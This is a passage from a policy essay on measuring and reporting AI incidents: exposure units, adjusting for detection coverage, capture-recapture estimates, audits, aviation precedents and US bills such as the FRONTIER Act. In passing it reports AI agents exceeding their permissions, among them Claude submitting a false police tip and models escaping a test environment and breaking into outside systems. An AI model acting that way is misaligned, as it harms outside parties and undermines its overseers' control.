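| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Harmful replies and bad advice | One can last a minute or several months |
| Users | Dependence and other harms that build up | Treats light and heavy users alike |
| Tokens, the word fragments a model processes | Very little, beyond computing load | A wordier model looks safer |
| Tasks | Mistakes in work with a clear end | A task can take minutes or days |
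| Agent-hours | Agents that run continuously | A faster model does more in each hour |
| Actions with real permissions | Unauthorized payments, deletions and submissions | One script can contain thousands of actions |

An agent's speed alone can change its incident rate per hour. If an agent causes 10 incidents per million tasks and takes two hours per task, its rate is 5 per million agent-hours. A successor that causes just as many incidents per task but works twice as fast would have a rate of 10 per million agent-hours.

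Actions with real permissions are the best unit for something like the Philadelphia tip, because they leave out the hours an agent spends reading or thinking. But firms have to count the actions inside scripts. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through scripts, each of which the logs recorded as a single call.

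Misuse has no good denominator, because attackers don't announce themselves and their failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Firms can still publish counts of confirmed misuse, but dividing those counts by total use would give a meaningless rate, since nearly all use is innocent.

Whatever the unit, firms should split both incidents and exposure by model version, task type, permissions and degree of supervision. Otherwise, the record of agents that can only read files could hide a high incident rate among agents that can spend money. Outsiders could then use the split data to calculate a standardised rate, as Tesla's road classes allowed for FSD. Published proposals cover incidents better than exposure. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has fields for the model version, the intended use, the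 level of autonomy and the connected tools, but not for how much the system was used in each category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires each record to identify how the agent failed, which most general databases leave optional.

### Adjusting for detection coverage

Take two invented firms whose agents each ran for 100 million hours. Firm A reports 12 incidents and Firm B reports 60, so B looks five times as dangerous. But A monitors 10% of its use and catches half of the incidents there, while B monitors 90% and catches 80%. Dividing each count by the share of incidents the firm would notice gives

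$$\text{A: } \frac{12}{0.10 \times 0.50} = 240 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{60}{0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 83$$

The ranking reverses, and A now has nearly three times as many incidents as B. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A has only 12 reports, so its total could plausibly be anywhere from about 125 to 420, but that whole range is above B's, which is about 64 to 107.

The calculation assumes that unmonitored use is as risky as monitored use. But a firm that can monitor only 10% of use will sensibly choose the riskiest 10%. If an unmonitored hour is less than about a quarter as risky as a monitored one at both firms, A is safer than B after all. Firms therefore need to disclose how they choose what to monitor, and they also need to monitor a random sample.

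They also need evidence for the catch rate, for example from planting known incidents and counting how many the monitors find. If A planted 20 and caught 10, its true catch rate could be anything from 27% to 73%, and that uncertainty alone puts its total between about 165 and 440. Automated monitors do miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

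This distortion has occurred in medicine. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel after the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people for those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 for the rest. Adding an estimate of missed cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The records had missed a larger share of cases among those deployed, so they understated the difference between the groups.

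### Using two sources to estimate missed incidents

The ALS researchers used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose a firm's monitors find 80 incidents, outsiders report 50, and 20 are on both lists. The monitors caught 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all incidents, then

$$N \approx \frac{80 \times 50}{20} = 200$$

The two lists contain 110 different incidents, so about 90 are missing from both. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 140 to 250.

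The estimate depends on the two lists being independent. If outsiders learn about incidents from the firm's own announcements, the lists overlap more. With 40 shared incidents instead of 20, the estimate would drop to 100, although nothing about the agents had changed. Poor matching raises the estimate. If an analyst recognizes only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, it doubles to 400.

Both sources tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 blatant and 900 subtle, and each source independently finds 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each list then has 170 incidents, with 73 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 396 instead of 1,000. The estimate also excludes harms that neither source could ever notice.

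Theodoro tested the method on the actions of AI agents, by replaying recorded sessions and repeatedly cutting off the systems that collected their logs. Two activity logs that went down at the same moment were nearly useless together. Their 95% range contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end, raised that to 269 of 277. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical faults such as late calls. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300.)

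Even then the method could fail without warning. In a separate simulation, the logs were somewhat more likely to lose actions that left no visible trace at the end. The range then contained the true value less than a fifth of the time, but was hardly any wider than before. An analyst can't detect this from the estimate and has to know how the logs work. For incidents, the best pair of sources is probably a firm's monitors and reports from the people affected, since they fail for different reasons. When the lists may not be independent, the number of different incidents on them (110 in the example) is safer to publish, as a minimum.

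### Fair baselines

For an agent that does a job people also do, human workers are the obvious baseline, but few employers record every mistake their staff make. An agent whose every action is logged will look worse than a clerk whose errors surface only when a customer complains. A company could solve this by randomly assigning similar invoices to clerks and agents, giving both the same payment limits, and having auditors check the results without knowing who processed which. It should also say whether the clerks were experienced, since that affects the baseline, just as including drunk drivers affects a human crash rate.

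An earlier model is a more convenient baseline because the same firm has logs for both. But people give better models harder work, and monitoring improves over time, so a safer model can have a higher recorded incident rate. The fairest comparison is to run both models during the same weeks, with the same monitors, and divide requests between them at random. This shows whether the new model is an improvement, though both could still be worse than a person.

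For chatbots, the relevant comparison is often with what would have happened without AI. Someone who asks about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents. This comparison is the most useful one for deciding whether people should have the product, but also the hardest to make, because there is no record of what users would have done without it. For misuse, the equivalent question is how much an attacker could have done without the model.

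### Rare catastrophes

None of these baselines helps much with disasters that have never happened. By the calculation used for Waymo's fatal crashes, 100 million agent-hours without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 3 per 100 million hours. If agents ran for a billion hours a year, there could still be about 30 catastrophes a year.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats each hour as an independent trial. Thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it in every copy on the same day. The record also describes earlier models and the permissions they had at the time. Years of safe use by agents that could only draft emails would be weak evidence about a more capable agent that can run a power station.

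Some events therefore deserve a report whatever the rate. Gomez and colleagues list three that should trigger one even before anyone is hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. But someone still has to establish that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues excluded one of their ten test cases, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Chat logs might have shown whether it did, if investigators had been able to get them.

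## Who should hold, check and publish AI incident data

Cruise had the full video of its car dragging a pedestrian when it filed two reports that omitted the dragging. The company involved in an incident usually holds the record, writes the account, chooses what to keep secret and decides when it counts as having noticed the incident. Reporting rules have to limit each of these powers.

A company will always hold the first record of an incident, because its own systems log what its model did. The rules should therefore require it to preserve the raw logs and attach them to its written account, so that a regulator can compare the two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable AI models, includes a useful rule on secrecy. A developer that redacted a published safety report would have to explain the redaction, keep the removed text for five years and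 send the regulator a complete copy. The bill doesn't apply this rule to incident reports, which would stay confidential, but the same rule would suit them.

Deciding when a company has noticed an incident is harder to control. Consumer Reports wants carmakers to have a duty to look for incidents. An AI company could escape a similar duty by building a product it can't monitor, so the rules should also require basic logging for any agent that can spend money, change files or submit forms.

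### From first notice to final report

A company rarely understands an incident when it first has to report it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend separate initial, follow-up and final reports. The regulator would assign a number to the initial report, and the company would use it on the later ones. In the table, the deadlines for the initial report come from the FRONTIER Act, and the other deadlines are illustrative.

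| Stage | Deadline | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, otherwise 72 hours | The system, what happened, who was harmed and the suspected cause, with each answer marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Full report | 15 days | Logs of what the model did, its version, instructions, tools and permissions, and who was in control |
| Update | 5 days after the company finds an error, an omission or an important new fact | The corrected fields, with the old version still visible |
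| Final report | 90 days | The cause, the remedy, the total harm and how much people used the system |

Updates have to cover omissions as well as new facts, to close the gap in the Order that the Cruise case exposed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as evidence that investigators are likely to need. For the false murder tip in Philadelphia, they would need Claude's instructions, the page it read, the text it entered and the limits on its web tool. A summary by Claude could not replace this evidence, because it could leave out the main fact, as Cruise's narrative did.

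Companies also have to keep logs longer than incidents take to surface. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have found nothing, and the police would still have an unexplained anonymous tip. A year seems a sensible minimum for logs of actions on other people's systems. Companies could delete ordinary conversations sooner, since those reveal more about users, but should keep everything related to a reported incident for five years.

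### What the public should see

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests varying a report's level of detail depending on whether it is for public release, reproducing the incident or a court case. The table below applies a similar idea. Sealed material would stay closed until an investigator or court gave a reason to open it.

| Subject | Public | Regulator only | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Incident number, cause number, month | Exact times | |
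| System | Developer, operator, model version, type of task | Full instructions and settings | |
| Harm | Type, severity level, number of people affected | Evidence for the severity level | Victims' names and medical records |
| Account | Ticked boxes and a short description | Log of the model's actions | Users' full conversations |
| Control | Whether the AI acted alone, advised or had approval | Approval records | Names of staff |
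| Discovery | Dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice; who found it | How the monitors work | |
| Security flaw | General type, and whether the owner has fixed it | Affected system and method, until the owner fixes it | Passwords and access tokens |
| Exposure | Monthly use by version, task type and permissions | Finer breakdowns | |
| Remedy | What the company changed | Test results | |

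Tesla redacts three fields in its crash reports. The equivalent fields are at least partly public here, because without them an outsider can't tell which product failed or how.

Publishing a report can expose the people in it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough to each contain a sufficient number of reports. "A 15-year-old from a named town, in hospital on March 3" could identify one child, so a publisher might instead write "a minor in the United States, first quarter", which could describe many. Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing names isn't enough, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data a company has pseudonymised.

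But publishing only categories would hide new kinds of failure. A crash form designed before October 2023 would probably have had no box for a car that stops and then drags someone. For incidents at level 3 or above, the regulator's staff could write a few sentences from the logs, without identifying details. This would take staff time, but the company could no longer decide what to leave out of the public account.

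Details of security flaws need a delay more than permanent secrecy. For example, a public report could state immediately that an agent had run commands on a university's server through a flaw in a script. The server's name and the exact method could wait until the university had fixed the flaw. The delay needs a limit, such as 90 days, after which the regulator would have to justify extending it. Otherwise an organization that never fixed its software could keep the details hidden indefinitely.

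### Checking reports against logs

An auditor who reads a few hundred random conversations will almost never find an incident that the company failed to report. If one conversation in a million causes reportable harm, a sample of 500 has about a one-in-2,000 chance of including such a case. Checking cases that the company's monitors flagged but its staff dismissed is much more productive.

Suppose monitors flag 50,000 sessions in a quarter, and staff report 100 of them as incidents. An auditor reads 500 of the 49,900 dismissed sessions and finds five that the company should have reported:

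$$\frac{5}{500} \times 49{,}900 \approx 499 \text{ missing incidents}$$

The plausible range is wide, about 160 to 1,160, but even its low end exceeds the number reported. The auditor would learn nothing about incidents the monitors never flagged, so planted tests are also necessary.

An outside tester should run those tests without warning the staff who handle alerts. For example, the tester could set up a fake government website and have an agent submit a false form to it. Before starting, the tester would give the regulator a sealed list of the tests so that nobody later counts them as real incidents.

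The test should follow each planted incident to the regulator. If the tester plants 100 incidents, the monitors might catch 80, staff might take 60 of those seriously, and the company might report 45 on time. The monitors' 80% detection rate would then be a poor guide to the share of real incidents that reach the public record. Companies could also learn to recognize the usual tests, so the tester should keep changing them and include versions of recent failures at other companies.

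### Researchers, staff and competitors

Quality Control Systems waited 641 days and went to court for the data behind the 40% Autosteer figure. Accredited researchers should be able to use the regulator-only fields without having to sue. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but the developer could require them to work on its premises and could limit their note-taking and copying. Researchers could accept similar restrictions, as long as the company could not veto what they published. The regulator should decide who is accredited, because companies might refuse their critics.

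Employees can report problems that auditors don't think to look for. About 109 people attended the Cruise meetings at which staff and executives discussed the dragging, and any of them could have told NHTSA. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed eleven AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that only four, those of Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI, clearly described a channel for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The other developers may have channels that their frameworks don't mention. An internal channel is of limited use if senior managers already know about the problem, so employees also need a way to reach the regulator and a ban on retaliation.

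The regulator also needs the power to demand the same data from competitors, as NHTSA did when it questioned Tesla and twelve other carmakers about driver assistance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that this announcement prompted Anthropic to run the search that found Claude's first three break-ins. A regulator with that power could have ordered every large developer to run the same search that week and report what it found and how many logs it had checked.

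### What aviation offers

Proposals for AI incident reporting often cite two American aviation institutions that do very different work. NASA runs one of them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. According to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), filing a report, even about one's own mistake, doesn't lead to discipline unless the person was grossly negligent. A pilot who misheard an altitude and corrected the mistake in time can therefore report a hazard that would otherwise leave little trace.

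Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often the mistakes they describe happen, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports might mean more danger or more trust in the system. It is also hard to say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, since aircraft and training have improved over the same decades.

EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, the removal of identifying details, and a "just culture" in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites this as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the person reporting. The example does show that, but it doesn't show how much safety improves as a result.

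Protection for people who report incidents would have to work differently in AI. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the aviation regulator controls. A software engineer has no such licence and is more likely to fear being fired, so a government promise of leniency would do little unless the law also limited the employer's power to fire people for reporting.

The NTSB, which investigates plane and car crashes, can recommend changes but can't impose them. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Members of Congress then worked with the board on a bill to implement its recommendations.

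The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has been less cooperative. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations. The FAA had not agreed to require a system that the NTSB's chair said could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it.

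The dispute shows both the weakness and the value of a separate investigator. The NTSB couldn't make the FAA act, but the FAA would have had an obvious reason to go easy on itself if it had run the investigation. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators aren't separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The Cruise case lacked that separation, since California's utilities commission relied on a review that Cruise and GM had paid for.

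A body that investigates AI incidents would have to be selective. The NTSB supports investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents, and a popular chatbot could produce that many minor incidents in a day. The body should be free to choose its cases, including a near miss that nobody else considers important.

### Incentives to look away

Strict reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose each report costs a company $50,000 in staff time, legal risk and bad publicity, and better monitoring would uncover 200 more incidents a year. Reporting them would cost $10 million a year, on top of the cost of the monitoring. If the law punishes only failures to report known incidents, the company can avoid both costs without penalty by not improving its monitoring.

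Penalties for failing planted tests and smaller fines for companies that find and report their own mistakes would change that calculation. The drawback is that people or software would have to read more private conversations. Regulators can limit this by requiring close monitoring mainly for agents that act on outside systems, and only random sampling of sensitive chats. Smaller companies would still find the duty expensive.

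A company that monitors well also looks worse than one that doesn't, because it finds more of its incidents. The remedy is to publish each company's detection coverage and test results beside its incident count, and not to rank companies by the count alone. This makes the figures harder to read, journalists may ignore the coverage figures, and totals adjusted for detection will often have ranges too wide to rank anyone. Even with these drawbacks, it is better than a ranking that rewards companies for monitoring badly.

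Broad reporting requirements can bring a regulator more reports than it can handle. A workable compromise is to require individual reports for incidents at level 3 or above and for near misses that could have been that serious, with automatic monthly counts of everything else. If a chatbot caused 1,000 reportable harms a day and 1% of them reached level 3, the company would file ten individual reports a day for those harms instead of 1,000. The monthly counts would still reveal small harms that add up, and detecting these is the main reason some researchers want companies to report every incident.

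This arrangement loses detail about minor cases that may be early warnings. The false tip in Philadelphia was a level 1 incident and would have appeared only in a monthly total, unless someone judged that it could easily have become serious. Companies would also be tempted to rate incidents as minor. Auditors should therefore re-rate a sample of the minor incidents, and the regulator should be able to request the logs for any of them.

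Protection from penalties is the hardest of these problems. Companies will report more candidly if their reports can't be used to fine them, but a company that knowingly released a dangerous product could then escape punishment by reporting it. The law should protect the act of reporting and leave the underlying conduct open to investigation. A company that promptly and fully reported an honest mistake would not be fined. Companies would get no protection for gross negligence, concealment or ignoring a known defect, and victims could still sue using evidence from outside the report.

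Under that rule, Cruise would have lost its protection when it left out the dragging. The drawback is that lawyers will review every sentence of a report in case a court later finds negligence, and reports will lose some useful candour. That seems acceptable for company reports, but individual employees should get broader protection because they have more to lose and usually less control over what went wrong.

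### Models that other companies run

A hospital might use an appointment assistant that a small software firm built on a large developer's model. If the assistant tells a patient to stop taking a medicine and the patient ends up in intensive care, the hospital knows about the injury, the software firm has the conversation, and only the developer can find out whether the same fault affects other products.

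Since NHTSA stopped requiring duplicate crash reports, each company involved in a crash has had to report it or make sure that another company has, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

Evidence about an AI incident is more likely to be split among several companies. The company that operates the product should file the first notice and get an incident number. Its suppliers should then add their logs under that number by a deadline. In this example, the small software firm would report, the hospital would confirm the injury, and the developer would search for similar cases. The software firm might worry about angering a supplier it depends on, so the law should forbid suppliers from cutting off customers for reporting.

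Developers don't seem well prepared for this role. Of the eleven in the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described ways to trace or monitor how others use their models or outputs.

Incident data is even harder to collect for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer, which leaves the developer with no logs. A company that offers the model as a service can report incidents like any other operator. But if someone runs a copy at home to make fake nude images of a classmate, only the victim, the school, the police or the website hosting the images is likely to report it.

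The FRONTIER Act would start the 72-hour clock when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer of an open-weight model has few ways to learn of incidents, so its record, like that of a carmaker without telemetry, could look clean because incidents go undetected. A public database should list that developer's detection coverage as unknown and present a low count as missing information rather than a sign of safety. A law can still require the developer to accept outside reports, pass them to the regulator and warn known operators about a fault, although the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

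For these models, a public reporting channel is essential. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that businesses in other industries typically have to report incidents, while users and the public may choose to. Public reports would include mistakes and malicious complaints, so the regulator should label them as unconfirmed until someone checks them.

### Proposals for an AI incident body

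Several organizations have proposed versions of these institutions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants citizens as well as companies to report incidents, and an independent agency to investigate the significant ones. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has drawn up a standard procedure for Utah to follow when investigating AI failures, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* A voluntary hub would be easiest to create, but the companies with the most to hide could choose not to report.

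Two bills in Congress would make reporting mandatory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require designated developers to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning of an incident. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation per day, and the reports would be shielded from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Moran argues that the government has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong. The bill would give it one, but the public would still depend on the press to learn about incidents.

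The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues, would make the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model reportable even if nobody got hurt. That would close an odd gap in California's law. The bill doesn't require usage figures, but it would let the Commerce Department add items to the report by regulation, so officials could require exposure data without a new law. The public would see only a yearly summary of anonymized totals, starting in 2028.

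The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, support the idea because the public learned of the July hacking incidents only through the companies' own disclosures. They want a market of verifiers outside the AI industry, like financial auditors.

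Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) defends the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and provides no route for whistleblowers. However, the bill's confidential channel accepts incident reports from members of the public, which presumably includes employees. The sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so an employee who used the channel could still lose their job.

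Some in the industry object to the cost and intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports criticism of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the bill's earlier draft. Audits give trade secrets another place to leak from, though letting auditors work only on the developer's premises would reduce that risk.

The objection about state law is stronger, since it took several agencies to expose Cruise's omission. The bill would override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. That would keep several agencies involved, although they would all depend on the same reports.

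The bill also gives one office a lot of power. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, receive the incident reports, and license and oversee the verifiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). If a verifier missed a serious failure, the office would have to examine its own decision to license that verifier. A separate investigator modelled on the NTSB would avoid this conflict, but it would add another agency, and the regulator could ignore its advice.

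Verifiers' independence from the companies is just as uncertain. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules, but each developer would choose its own verifier. Few companies are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could put a verifier out of business. The regulator could instead assign verifiers and rotate them every few years. That would weaken the competition Freedman and Hadfield hope for, but competition for clients could also reward the most lenient verifier.

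The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
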